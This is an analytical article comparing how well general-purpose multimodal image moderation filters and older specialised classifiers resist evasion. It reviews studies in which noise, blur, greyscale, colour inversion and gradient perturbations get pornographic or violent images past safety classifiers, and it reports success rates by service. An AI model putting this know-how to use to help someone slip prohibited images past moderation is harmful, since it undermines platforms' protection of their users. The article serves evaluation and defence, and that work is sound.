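# Are General-Purpose AI Image Filters Easier to Evade Than Specialised Classifiers?

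## How image filters work and how their robustness is measured

An image filter is a program that checks pictures for content that a platform prohibits, such as pornography, graphic violence or the promotion of self-harm. Social media companies run filters on user uploads, and companies with image generators run them on the generated images. Most older filters are specialised classifiers, which detect one or a few kinds of prohibited image. Since 2024, several companies have released general filters, which use a large multimodal model (one that takes both text and images as input) and aim to apply many policies at once. A user can try to get a prohibited picture past a filter by altering it before upload, for example by adding noise, changing its colours, rotating it or laying text over it. Any platform about to replace one type of filter with the other needs to know whether these simple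 alterations work better against general filters than against specialised classifiers.

The main arguments for replacing specialised classifiers with general-purpose models are accuracy and coverage. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues at TikTok (2025) compared a multimodal model with traditional video classifiers. The multimodal model raised F1, a score that combines how many violations a filter finds with how often its flags are right, by 66.5%. It needed only 2% of the fine-tuning data, and in live use the system increased the volume of automatic moderation by 41%. Upkeep also matters, because a classifier that maps pictures straight to policy labels needs retraining for every new policy (*Summarize, Judge, Refine*, 2026). The same is true of large multimodal models trained that way. Some general filters avoid the problem by taking the policy as a written instruction along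 with the picture.

None of these advantages concerns altered pictures, and neither do Meta's figures for its own change of systems or its staff's complaints about it. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta told the Guardian its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations, while staff complained that the systems miss nuance and remove posts they should leave up. Both sides were comparing AI with human reviewers.

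### From upload to decision

A filter first resizes the picture to its model's input size. The current versions of NudeNet, a free nudity detector, use models trained at 320 by 320 or 640 by 640 pixels, according to NudeNet's *Lightweight Nudity Detection* page. A twelve-megapixel photograph reduced to the smaller size keeps less than 1% of its pixels. Resizing may average out some fine noise, depending on the method used, but a change of colour across the whole picture will survive.

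The resized picture goes to the vision encoder, which turns it into numbers that later parts of the model use. A common design, the vision transformer, divides the image into non-overlapping patches, arranges them in a sequence and passes the sequence through a transformer, a network that updates the numbers for each patch using those for all the others. In a typical multimodal model, the language part receives information about the picture only through the encoder. If an alteration distorts the encoder's output badly enough, the language part's knowledge of policy cannot correct the error.

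What comes next differs between filters. In many specialised classifiers a small final stage turns the encoder's output into a score. A general filter can get a score out of a language model by putting a yes/no question to it and comparing the two possible answers. Shieldstral, a filter from the French company Mistral AI, works like this. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, take the model's raw output for the word "yes", z_yes, and for the word "no", z_no, and compute

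s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The filter flags the picture if s exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.5.

Under this formula, some flagged pictures are much easier to get past the filter than others, because the score depends only on the gap between the two outputs, d = z_yes − z_no. Dividing through gives s = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). At a threshold of 0.5, a picture with a gap of 2 scores 0.88 and stays flagged until an alteration reduces the gap by more than 2, while a picture with a gap of 0.2 scores 0.55 and needs only a tenth of that shift. An alteration that reduces every picture's gap by the same amount will therefore unflag only those that were already close to the threshold. The operator can make evasion harder by lowering the threshold to 0.2, which keeps a picture flagged until its gap falls below about −1.4. The first picture would then need a shift of 3.4 instead of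 2, but the filter would also flag more harmless pictures.

Google's filter ShieldGemma 2 computes its score in a similar way, with two extra settings: a temperature, which widens or narrows the gap between the two answers, and a constant that draws scores towards one half. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) lists the lack of an adjustable threshold as a shortcoming of some earlier filters, which return only "safe" or "unsafe". Other filters produce a written verdict. LlavaGuard, from a group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt, returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the best-fitting category of harm, and a short explanation in plain language.

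In the last step, the platform can block the picture, send it to a human reviewer or look more closely at the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat its filter's scores as signals for their policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A picture that gets past the filter may therefore still be removed for other reasons, and tests of filters alone do not measure such removals.

### Breadth of task and amount of pretraining

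The distinction between "specialised" and "general" filters combines two properties. One is the breadth of the task, meaning how many kinds of harm the filter should detect. The other is pretraining, meaning how much the model had learned about images in general before it was trained on prohibited ones. Broad filters are often extensively pretrained, but they don't have to be, and pretraining may well matter more for robustness. Four types of filter illustrate the difference.

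*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of eight filters, lists the older version of NudeNet as an Xception network trained only on labelled images from NudeNet's own dataset. Networks of this kind, trained from scratch for a narrow task, were the most vulnerable in its tests. The current NudeNet does not fit this description, because its models build on the object detector YOLOv8.

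A small classifier built on a pretrained encoder benefits from a great deal of pretraining, whether its task is narrow or broad. The usual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their accompanying texts. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) describes a filter called Q16, which was made by leaving CLIP unchanged and tuning only two lists of numbers, one representing acceptable pictures and the other inappropriate ones. The filter compares the encoder's output with both and picks the closer match. Its full training set held 1,506 images, far too few to train a network from scratch. LAION, which publishes large image datasets, took a similar approach to sexual content. Its detector is a small network on top of CLIP's output, according to NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw* documentation. That detector's task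 is about as narrow as NudeNet's, while Q16 looks for inappropriate content in general, but in their pretraining both are closer to the general filters than to the older NudeNet.

To filter images with a prompted multimodal model, the operator gives a general-purpose model the picture and an instruction, without training it for moderation. Qu and colleagues tested LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V this way. Their instructions ranged from a bare request to classify the image as safe or unsafe to a version that spelled out the prohibited content and told the model to forget its own definition. Because the replies were sometimes long sentences, a second, smaller language model sorted them into safe, unsafe and uncertain. This approach can cover whatever content the instruction describes, but detection is often poor. On the test images in *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024),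 the small version of the open model Llava-OneVision caught 4% of the unsafe pictures, the larger version caught 29%, and GPT-4o caught 56%.

Fine-tuning the multimodal model for moderation addresses this problem and produces the last type of filter. When Helff and colleagues trained the same two Llava-OneVision models on 4,571 examples, the share of unsafe pictures caught rose to 87% and 91%. The resulting filter, LlavaGuard, has versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and covers nine categories, including hate, nudity, animal cruelty and disasters. It receives a written policy with each picture. In part of the training data, the group marked a normally prohibited category as permitted, which changed the correct answer from unsafe to safe, so the model had to use the policy to answer correctly.

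ShieldGemma 2 is a fine-tuned version of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It covers sexually explicit material, violence and gore, and dangerous content. Operators can write their own policies, but the ShieldGemma Team lists the lack of specific training beyond those three categories as a limitation. Although the filter is built on a large multimodal model, its range of tasks is not much wider than that of some older classifiers. A difference in robustness between it and NudeNet would therefore be some evidence about the effect of pretraining but little about the effect of policy coverage.

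Shieldstral is the broadest of these filters. According to Mistral AI's August 2026 post *Introducing Shieldstral*, the operator writes the policy as a plain question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor, and gets a score back without retraining the model. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and public weights. Calvi and colleagues trained it on about 54.1 million samples, of which 4.5 million were multimodal. It reached an average F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for the next best filter.

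A filter's training also affects its robustness. Calvi and colleagues adjusted only the language part of the model, so the vision encoder kept what it had learned in pretraining. Because modifying images at scale is difficult, they varied the questions instead, generating about 2,000 wordings. The LlavaGuard group similarly varied the policies. The ShieldGemma Team used "adversarial" training data, by which it means pictures generated to fall close to the boundary of a policy. Leaving those pictures out lowered F1 for dangerous content from 93.7% to 91.3%. This training prepares a filter for unfamiliar rules and borderline subjects, but its performance on blurred or recoloured pictures probably depends much more on the pretraining of the underlying model.

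The best-known commercial general filter is OpenAI's omni-moderation, which is free for developers. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as based on GPT-4o, which places it among or close to the fine-tuned multimodal models. It returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. For images, it covers only violence, self-harm and sexual content. Hate, harassment and illicit advice are text-only categories, and an image sent without text automatically scores 0 on them, so a hateful image that passes does not count as an evasion.

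OpenAI has published little else that would help to predict robustness. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) briefly describes the training data as a mix of de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic examples. It gives performance figures only for text and does not describe the vision encoder or how the service resizes images. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that thresholds based on its scores may need recalibration, so the results of a robustness test are valid only for a limited time.

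Even less is public about Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch, two older commercial services. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), who tested both alongside omni-moderation in *Old Tricks, New Models*, note that neither Amazon nor Google discloses enough about the architecture to show what kind of model it uses. Either service could be a small classifier on a pretrained encoder, something larger, or a mixture. Any difference in robustness between one of them and omni-moderation therefore applies only to those two products and cannot serve as a clean comparison of specialised and general filters.

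### Measuring what an alteration does

On unaltered images, recall is the share of unsafe images that a filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. Both depend on whose rules define "unsafe", which makes published comparisons hard to interpret. In the two here, each team's filter looks best under its own policy. On the LlavaGuard group's images, omni-moderation has a recall of 45% and LlavaGuard 91%. On the ShieldGemma Team's images of violence, under that team's policy, LlavaGuard catches every unsafe image, but only 40% of its flags are right, against 80% for ShieldGemma 2.

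Partly for this reason, robustness tests often start from the filter's own answers. Alecci and colleagues first submit the clean picture, keep it only if the service flags it, and then check whether the flag survives the alteration. Their attack success rate is

(images flagged before the alteration and judged safe after it) / (images flagged before the alteration).

Some alterations can be strengthened until an image passes any filter, but by then the image is useless. Tests therefore need to limit the damage. Alecci and colleagues measure it with MS-SSIM, a score of structural similarity between two images on which 1 means identical.

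Robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified after alteration. If the test contains only unsafe images, robust accuracy equals 100% minus the attack success rate as defined above. This no longer holds if the test also includes harmless images, because a harmless image that the filter starts to flag after a colour change lowers robust accuracy but does not affect the attack success rate.

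Both measures exclude images that the filter initially missed, which can reverse a comparison between filters. For example, two hypothetical filters might be tested on the same 100 unsafe images. Filter A flags 60 and misses 3 of those after they are altered. Filter B flags 95 and misses 10 of those after alteration. This example assumes that neither filter later flags an image it initially missed.

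| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before alteration | 60 | 95 |
| Lost through alteration | 3 | 10 |
| Attack success rate, flagged images only | 5% | 10.5% |
| Still flagged after alteration | 57 | 85 |
| Attack success rate, all unsafe images | 43% | 15% |

By the usual attack success rate, A is twice as robust as B, yet a platform would catch 85 of the altered pictures with B and only 57 with A. The last row shows the result when a study counts every unsafe test image that the filter classifies as safe after alteration, including images it had already missed before. This reverses the ranking, so readers need to know which images are in the denominator of an attack success rate.

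B's higher rate in the third row doesn't necessarily mean that it is more fragile. B might flag all 60 pictures that A flags, plus 35 harder ones. If alteration makes each filter miss 3 of the shared 60, and B also misses 7 of the other 35, the whole difference in their rates comes from pictures that A never caught. Those pictures are likely to be close to the threshold, where a small shift is enough to evade the filter. The fairest comparison uses pictures that both filters flag before alteration, and also reports each filter's recall after alteration.

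Recall can also mislead, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall and an attack success rate of zero. Only the false positive rate reveals the problem, and even small differences in that rate matter on a large platform because prohibited pictures are rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. At that proportion, a million pictures would include about 1,500 violent ones. If all of those had been altered, replacing A with B would raise the number caught from 855 to 1,275. But if B's false positive rate were just a tenth of a percentage point higher than A's, B would also flag about 1,000 more harmless pictures. Whether the extra 420 catches are worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged pictures, and judging this requires false positive rates measured at the same threshold as robustness.

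### Who is altering the picture

An attack success rate also applies only to a particular kind of attacker. The simplest is a blind attacker, who applies a transformation (a change made without knowledge of the filter, such as blur or rotation) and uploads the result without knowing whether it will pass. The success rate of a single transformation is the right measure for this attacker. Many of the altered images a platform receives may not be hostile, since ordinary users also compress, crop and recolour pictures.

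An attacker who can query the filter has an advantage, because failed attempts have few consequences. If ten different transformations each got 5% of flagged pictures past the filter, together they would get about 40% past if their successes were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The true figure will usually be lower, because a picture far from the threshold tends to resist all of them, but it will still exceed 5%. How much an attacker can query depends on the deployment. Omni-moderation is open to any developer within rate limits, so someone who suspects that a platform uses it can test pictures on it before posting them. If a filter runs only inside a platform, the attacker sees at most whether a post stays up, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account.

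The strongest attacker has the model's weights and can use its gradients to compute an optimised perturbation, a small change to the image's pixels. The gradient gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel would lower the filter's score. Thousands of such changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large shift in the score. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, but Alecci and colleagues cite earlier work in which this succeeded much less often when the two models differed in training data, architecture or class balance.

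Public weights make the strongest attack more realistic for several of these filters. LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral are free to download, as is CLIP, the encoder used by Q16 and LAION's detector. A platform that fine-tunes a private copy hides part of the model, but if it trains only the language part, as Mistral did, the encoder is still the public one.

Results for one type of attacker do not carry over to another. Qu and colleagues found that filters built on multimodal models were vulnerable to optimised perturbations, though generally more resilient than conventional classifiers. Alecci and colleagues used no gradients, and their results concern people who know nothing about the filter they are trying to evade.

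## How robust the specialised classifiers were

Replacing a specialised classifier can only make a platform less robust if the old classifier was robust. Tests from 2017 to 2019 suggest that most were not. Noise defeated nearly every commercial service that researchers tried, although two pornography detectors resisted milder alterations well. These results describe services from seven to nine years ago, before any company sold a filter built on a large multimodal model.

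### Early tests on ordinary photographs

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested Google's image-analysis service on a single day in April 2017. The service labelled objects, detected faces, read text and rated how likely a picture was to contain adult or violent material. The researchers added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and increased it until the service returned completely different labels. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, this took an average noise density of 14.25%, though people could still easily recognise the objects. On 40 portraits, the service stopped detecting the face at an average noise density of 23.8%.

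Hosseini and colleagues warned that an uploader could get inappropriate pictures past a filter in the same way. But they tested only labels, faces and text, not the adult and violence ratings. Naming an object among thousands of possibilities is a different task from deciding whether a picture is pornographic, so noise that causes a wrong label may be too weak to change an adult rating.

The same caution applies to *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, by Goodman and Wei (2019), two researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They altered 100 pictures of cats with noise, rotation and conversion to a single colour or to grey, then sent the results to the labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They counted a success when the top label was no longer "cat". At the most effective settings, the success rate was 98% against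 Google and Clarifai, 100% against Microsoft and 54% against Amazon.

These rates probably overstate the effect. The scoring rule counts an answer of "mammal" as an escape. Microsoft's service had also labelled only 58 of the 100 cats correctly before any alteration, and Goodman and Wei do not mention leaving out the other 42. They guessed that Amazon's service did better because it cleaned up pictures before classifying them, but they could not see inside the service to check.

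### Five moderation services in 2019

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested actual filters run by Amazon, Microsoft (Azure), Google, Alibaba and Baidu. They collected 300 pictures through image searches, 100 each of pornography, violence and politicians, and sent them to detectors for each category, though not every company offered all three. They measured the attack success rate among the pictures each detector flagged, and counted a success only if the verdict changed completely. A drop from "very likely" to "likely" did not count.

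Their main result is that simple image processing evaded every detector about 100% of the time. The figure is correct, but it comes from the most effective of five alterations. The results for pornography, the only category that all five companies covered, show how much the success rate varied between alterations.

| Pornography detectors, 2019 | Amazon | Azure | Google | Alibaba | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
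| Pictures flagged before alteration, out of 100 | 84 | 54 | 90 | 67 | 95 |
| Success rate: greyscale | 11% | 22% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate: Gaussian noise (random changes to all pixels) | 46% | 56% | 54% | 3% | 2% |
| Success rate: black and white only, with no greys | 98% | 88% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Success rate: brightness, raised until the picture passed | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 55% |
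| Success rate: salt-and-pepper noise, raised until the picture passed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Salt-and-pepper noise reached 100% everywhere because Li and colleagues kept adding more until each picture passed. They limited the noise to keep the content visible, but still allowed it to replace up to half of the pixels. They also acknowledge that strong brightening and conversion to pure black and white considerably degraded the pornographic pictures. The 100% result shows that enough noise will defeat any of the detectors, which is probably true of every filter. Greyscale rarely got pornography past the detectors, and this result is more informative because greyscale has no strength to increase and leaves the content easy to see.

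The detectors for violence and politicians were less robust. Gaussian noise got 43% to 76% of flagged pictures past them, and greyscale got 7% to 84% past. For violence, though, low recall was often a bigger problem than fragility. Google's detector missed 70 of the 100 violent pictures before any alteration, and greyscale got about nine (31%) of the other 30 past it.

Alibaba's and Baidu's pornography detectors are the best evidence that a specialised classifier could be robust to mild alterations. Neither company's violence detector was nearly as robust. Converting pictures to greyscale got none of the flagged pornographic ones past Baidu's detectors, but 84% of the flagged violent ones. An attack that changed a limited number of pixels succeeded 13% of the time against Baidu's pornography detector and 88% of the time against its violence detector.

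Li and colleagues speculate that companies put more work into the content that worries them most, and that strict Chinese censorship made pornography the priority for Alibaba and Baidu. This is plausible, but Baidu's detector may instead have learned poor cues for violence, since violent scenes vary more than pornographic ones and it had found only 32 of 100. Google's results fit the theory only in part. Li and colleagues suggest that Google cared more about violence, and the limited pixel changes did fool its violence detector less often than its pornography detector (8% against 59%), but Gaussian noise fooled both about equally often.

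### Altered pictures on real platforms in 2018

In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues looked for evidence that uploaders actually used such alterations, which laboratory tests cannot provide. They collected 4.04 million pictures between March and August 2018 from two Chinese sites, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Their software found 4,353 altered pornographic pictures carrying advertisements, or about one in 930. The share was 0.42% on Weibo and 0.09% on Tieba. In a sample of 80,000 pictures from popular tweets, they found six.

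Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to censorship. Chinese sites regularly removed ordinary pornography, which gave advertisers a reason to disguise theirs. If so, the amount of evasion on a platform depends partly on how strictly it moderates, and a site with few altered pictures may not have a robust filter.

The counts are rough. The software searched only for pictures with text or a QR code, so it missed altered pornography that advertised nothing. In a test set where half the pictures were altered advertisements, it was right about 91% of the pictures it flagged. That share could be lower among real uploads, where such pictures are rare, though Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 of the pictures they found as confirmed.

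Yuan and colleagues then ran four pornography classifiers on the 4,353 pictures. Recall ranged from 28.5% for Clarifai's classifier to 39.7% for Yahoo's publicly released one, with Google's and Baidu's in between, and 35.6% of the pictures got past all four. These figures understate the classifiers' recall, because the study included a picture only if at least one of the four missed it. If all four had caught another 4,353 altered pictures, which the study would have left out, Yahoo's recall on the full set would have been about 70%. The sample also excludes anything that the two sites had blocked at upload. Even so, more than 1,500 pictures that got past all four classifiers were circulating on major platforms that banned pornography.

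Many of the pictures were closely related. One advertising campaign accounted for 1,325 of them, and 1,238 of those were variants of a single image. Yuan and colleagues also looked for imperceptible changes like those made by optimised perturbations, and found none that evaded all four classifiers. The advertisers seem to have relied on a fixed set of visible alterations. Although the filter had missed the pictures, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that posted them by the end of August 2018. On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts were still active.

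### Why a narrow classifier can fail

In training, a classifier learns whatever features separate the two groups of pictures. If skin colour alone does this well, training does little to make the network learn the shapes of bodies, and the shortcut fails when someone changes the colours. A small training set makes this worse because it contains few unusual pictures on which the shortcut would fail. This fits the weakness that Qu and colleagues later found in networks trained from scratch.

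Yuan and colleagues found signs of such a shortcut when they altered 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and submitted them to Google's and Yahoo's classifiers. Among the recoloured pictures, those closest to skin colour were the easiest to detect. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that greyscale got only 4% of pornographic pictures past Google, because a score can fall a long way without crossing the threshold. A detector may use colour and still have enough other evidence to flag most grey pictures.

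Specialised classifiers are also vulnerable to changes in fine detail. The first layer of an image network typically responds to edges and textures, and noise adds false edges while blur removes real ones. Yuan and colleagues examined the first layer of Yahoo's network and found that the alterations had badly degraded these features, so the later layers received poor information.

Gaps in the training data can also make classifiers less robust. Yahoo's description of its training, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, mentions horizontal flips and random crops, but not rotation or noise. Both Yahoo's and Google's classifiers performed much better on some rotations than others, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the training sets lacked images at the difficult rotations.

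### The case for retraining against known tricks

Engineers can fill such gaps through augmentation, adding altered copies of the training pictures with their original labels. A classifier trained on many grey pornographic pictures can no longer reduce its training error by relying on skin colour, so it has to learn cues that remain when the colour is removed.

Goodman and Wei tested a defence on a small scale. They trained a network to distinguish four kinds of animal, then retrained it with randomly rotated and grey copies of the pictures and passed incoming pictures through a noise filter. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80% on rotated pictures, from 40% to 80% on single-colour ones and from 50% to 95% on those with salt-and-pepper noise. The retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.5%. But accuracy remained low on an alteration the defence was not designed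 for. When Goodman and Wei blended a second image into the picture, it rose only from 25% to 40%.

Cleaning up pictures without retraining the classifier is less dependable. Hosseini and colleagues had reported that a noise filter restored most of Google's labels. In Li and colleagues' tests, a filter suited to salt-and-pepper noise cut that attack's success rate on pornography from 100% to 8% at Amazon and 7% at Alibaba, but left it at 100% at Azure and Google. The same filter raised the success rate of Gaussian noise against Alibaba's detector from 3% to 42%.

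Besides using augmentation, a platform can retrain its classifier on altered pictures that the classifier missed. When a user reports one, a moderator labels it, and engineers add it to the training set along with similarly altered copies of other pictures. After retraining, that alteration works less often, and uploaders have to find a new one. On Tieba, where one campaign posted more than a thousand variants of the same image, retraining on even a few of them might have helped a great deal.

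This process gives specialised classifiers an advantage. A small classifier for one kind of harm is easy to retrain, and the engineers need altered examples of only that harm. A general filter needs them for every category, unless what it learns about grey nudity carries over to grey violence. Calvi and colleagues avoided that effort when they trained Shieldstral. A platform that rents a filter from another company usually cannot retrain it at all. If the platform switches to a rented filter from a classifier it has corrected for years, it may lose the benefit of those corrections.

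However, the advantage comes from the maintenance and has little to do with the classifier being narrow. A platform can also fine-tune a general filter on the evasions it has caught, if it controls the filter's weights. The general filter might need fewer examples than a specialised classifier, since the multimodal model at TikTok needed little fine-tuning data, although that result did not concern altered pictures. Training on caught evasions also has limits for either type of filter. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* that training on known alterations helps against unfamiliar ones, but with diminishing returns.

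### Little public evidence of hardening

How far platforms hardened their private classifiers in this way is mostly unknown. One reason is that companies keep some defences confidential. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Facebook AI researchers Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) write that they must do so because violators adjust their methods as they learn how a platform detects them. The survey confirms that violators adapted to detection, but it gives no before-and-after figures for altered pictures.

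The remaining evidence is indirect. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) states that Google's service had become more robust over the preceding few years, but shows that rotation still changed its labels. Li and colleagues reported their attacks to the companies and received positive replies, but published no retest. Targeted retraining could explain the strength of the two Chinese pornography detectors, but so could large training sets or a cautious threshold. A private classifier could have been much more robust than any that researchers could test. Only the platform that ran it would know, and it would have to repeat the test on its own altered uploads before replacing the classifier.

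### Why the old rates are no baseline for 2026

The success rates from 2019 measure different things from those that Alecci and colleagues reported in 2026, so the difference between them does not show the effect of moving to general filters. Hosseini and colleagues and Goodman and Wei did not test moderation. Yuan and colleagues used pictures that at least one classifier had missed, whereas Alecci and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from a large pornography dataset and kept the ones the service flagged.

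The studies also differ in how strongly they altered the pictures. Li and colleagues increased salt-and-pepper noise, within a wide range, until it worked. Alecci and colleagues set minimum levels of similarity to the original, measured by MS-SSIM, and for each level used the strongest alteration they had tested that still met it. Picture size may also matter, because Li and colleagues shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before altering it. Noise in a picture that small probably does more harm than the same density of noise in a large photograph, where a filter's own resizing can average some of it out.

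The services have also changed. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) notes that cloud vision services change without adequate notice to the developers who use them, so "Google" in 2019 and "Google" in 2026 may refer to quite different models. OpenAI's omni-moderation has no 2019 result.

The greyscale test on Google's pornography detector is the closest to a fair comparison. Both teams counted only pictures that Google had flagged, both treated "likely" and "very likely" as flags, and greyscale conversion has no adjustable strength. But the 2019 rate of 4% is based on about four pictures out of 90, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even a clear change since then would only describe one company's service over seven years. It would not show the effect of switching to a general filter, because Google has not disclosed its architecture.

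## Noise, blur and colour changes: a 2026 test of three commercial services

In a July 2026 study, Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation to test seven transformations on pictures from three public datasets. Every service let through some altered pictures that it had flagged before the change, but the rates varied widely. Swapping the colour channels got 0.8% of flagged pornography past Google, while inverting the colours got 44% past Amazon.

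Three of the transformations have no adjustable strength: greyscale conversion, inversion (which produces a photographic negative) and the channel swap, which exchanges the red, green and blue values. Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and the two kinds of blur can be applied at different strengths.

Alecci and colleagues compared the three services on 1,000 pictures from LSPD, a large pornography dataset. They ran the tests on violence, self-harm and memes only on OpenAI's filter, which is free, because testing every service would have cost too much.

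The success rates count only pictures that the service flagged before they were altered, but each service reports flags differently. For Google, a picture counted as flagged if it was rated in the top two steps of the five-step likelihood scale described in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*. Amazon's service gives each label a confidence score and by default returns only labels scoring 50% or more, according to the AWS documentation page *ModerationLabel*. Alecci and colleagues do not state whether they kept that default. For OpenAI, they used the service's yes-or-no decision.

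### How the similarity limit works

Alecci and colleagues used MS-SSIM to keep ruined pictures out of the main comparison. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, proposed this score in 2003 to predict how people would rate the quality of a distorted picture. It compares small windows at the same place in the original and the altered version, looking at brightness, contrast and structure. The structure term is

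s = (σ_xy + C) / (σ_x σ_y + C),

where σ_x and σ_y measure how much the pixel values vary within each window, σ_xy measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant that keeps the result stable in flat areas. The term is close to 1 if light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. It is near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and negative if light and dark have changed places.

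The calculation then halves the size of both pictures and repeats the comparison, for five scales in all. The final score is the product of the results, each raised to a power that sets its weight. From full size to smallest, the powers are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333. Wang and his co-authors derived them from the judgements of eight viewers, who picked out pictures that looked equally bad but were distorted at different scales.

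Because the weight at full size is small, even heavy fine grain lowers the score only slightly. If noise cuts the similarity at full size to 0.1 and leaves the other scales alone, the score falls only to about 0.90 (0.1 to the power 0.0448). The same loss at the middle scale would halve the score. Real noise affects several scales at once, but much of it averages out as the picture shrinks.

For each minimum score, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest alteration they tested that still met it. With a minimum of 0.6, a noisy picture that scores 0.5 does not count as a success, even if it passes the filter. Lowering the minimum allows stronger alterations, and the success rates rise.

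This makes the comparison between services fairer, but a score of 0.6 is not a known boundary between usable and ruined pictures. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik checked MS-SSIM against human ratings of 344 compressed pictures and found a correlation of 0.97, but their plot covers only scores from 0.7 to 1. Their viewers also rated quality, and a picture can look terrible while its subject remains obvious. The success rates at 0.6 may therefore include pictures that nobody would want to post, and the limit may exclude others that would still serve an uploader's purpose.

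The limit applies only to the four adjustable transformations. It would work poorly for inversion, because reversing light and dark makes the structure term negative even though people can still recognise the subject. Alecci and colleagues applied the three one-step changes once to each picture and evaluated the results directly.

### Results on pornography

| Success rate among flagged pictures | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
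|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Channel swap | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Inverting the colours affected Amazon's service the most. It had flagged 962 of the unaltered pictures but judged 423 of them safe after inversion. Google's service missed 62 of the 985 it had flagged, and OpenAI's missed 74 of 912.

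The 95% interval for inversion runs from about 4.8% to 7.8% for Google and from 6.3% to 9.9% for OpenAI. The difference between them is 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 4.2, so the test does not establish which handles inverted pictures better. The test used the same 1,000 pictures for all three services, so a picture-by-picture comparison might show which is better.

On greyscale, OpenAI's filter lost 38 pictures, compared with 17 for Amazon's and 11 for Google's, a gap too large to be due to chance. Google's service had the lowest rate on all three one-step changes, though its lead over OpenAI's is within sampling error for inversion and the channel swap. Its greyscale rate is also below the 4% from 2019, but that figure is based on about four pictures.

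Salt-and-pepper noise seriously weakened all three filters. Even Google's and OpenAI's, which handled colour changes fairly well, stopped flagging almost a third of the pictures they had originally flagged. The difference between those two is again within sampling error.

An uploader who can try all three one-step changes on each picture will succeed at least as often as with the most effective change alone, and at most as often as the three success rates added together. That gives a range of 6.3% to 8.2% for Google, 8.1% to 13.6% for OpenAI and 44.0% to 48.9% for Amazon. Trying all three changes instead of only the most effective one would therefore help little against Google or Amazon. It might help more against OpenAI if different changes get different pictures past the filter.

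### How much pornography each service still caught

All 1,000 pictures came from a pornography dataset, so recall after alteration can be calculated from the same counts. This assumes that the dataset's labels are right and that the service still misses every picture it missed before alteration.

| Pictures flagged, out of 1,000 | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 962 | 985 | 912 |
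| Greyscale | 945 | 974 | 874 |
| Channel swap | 932 | 977 | 900 |
| Colour inversion | 539 | 923 | 838 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 524 | 673 | 635 |

If an uploader inverted all 1,000 pictures, 77 would get past Google's service, 162 past OpenAI's and 461 past Amazon's. OpenAI's filter would let through about twice as many as Google's, although the two services' attack success rates are statistically indistinguishable. Of the 85 extra pictures, 73 are due to OpenAI's lower recall on unaltered pictures and only 12 to the inversion. A platform choosing between the two on this evidence should pay more attention to how many unaltered pictures each one misses.

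Those misses may have more to do with where OpenAI set its threshold than with what its model can recognise. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, ran OpenAI's and Amazon's services on 1,500 AI-generated pictures that people had rated for harm. At a cut-off of 0.5, OpenAI's service caught 30.4% of the sexual pictures, and 98.2% of its flags were correct. Amazon's caught 70.7%, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct.

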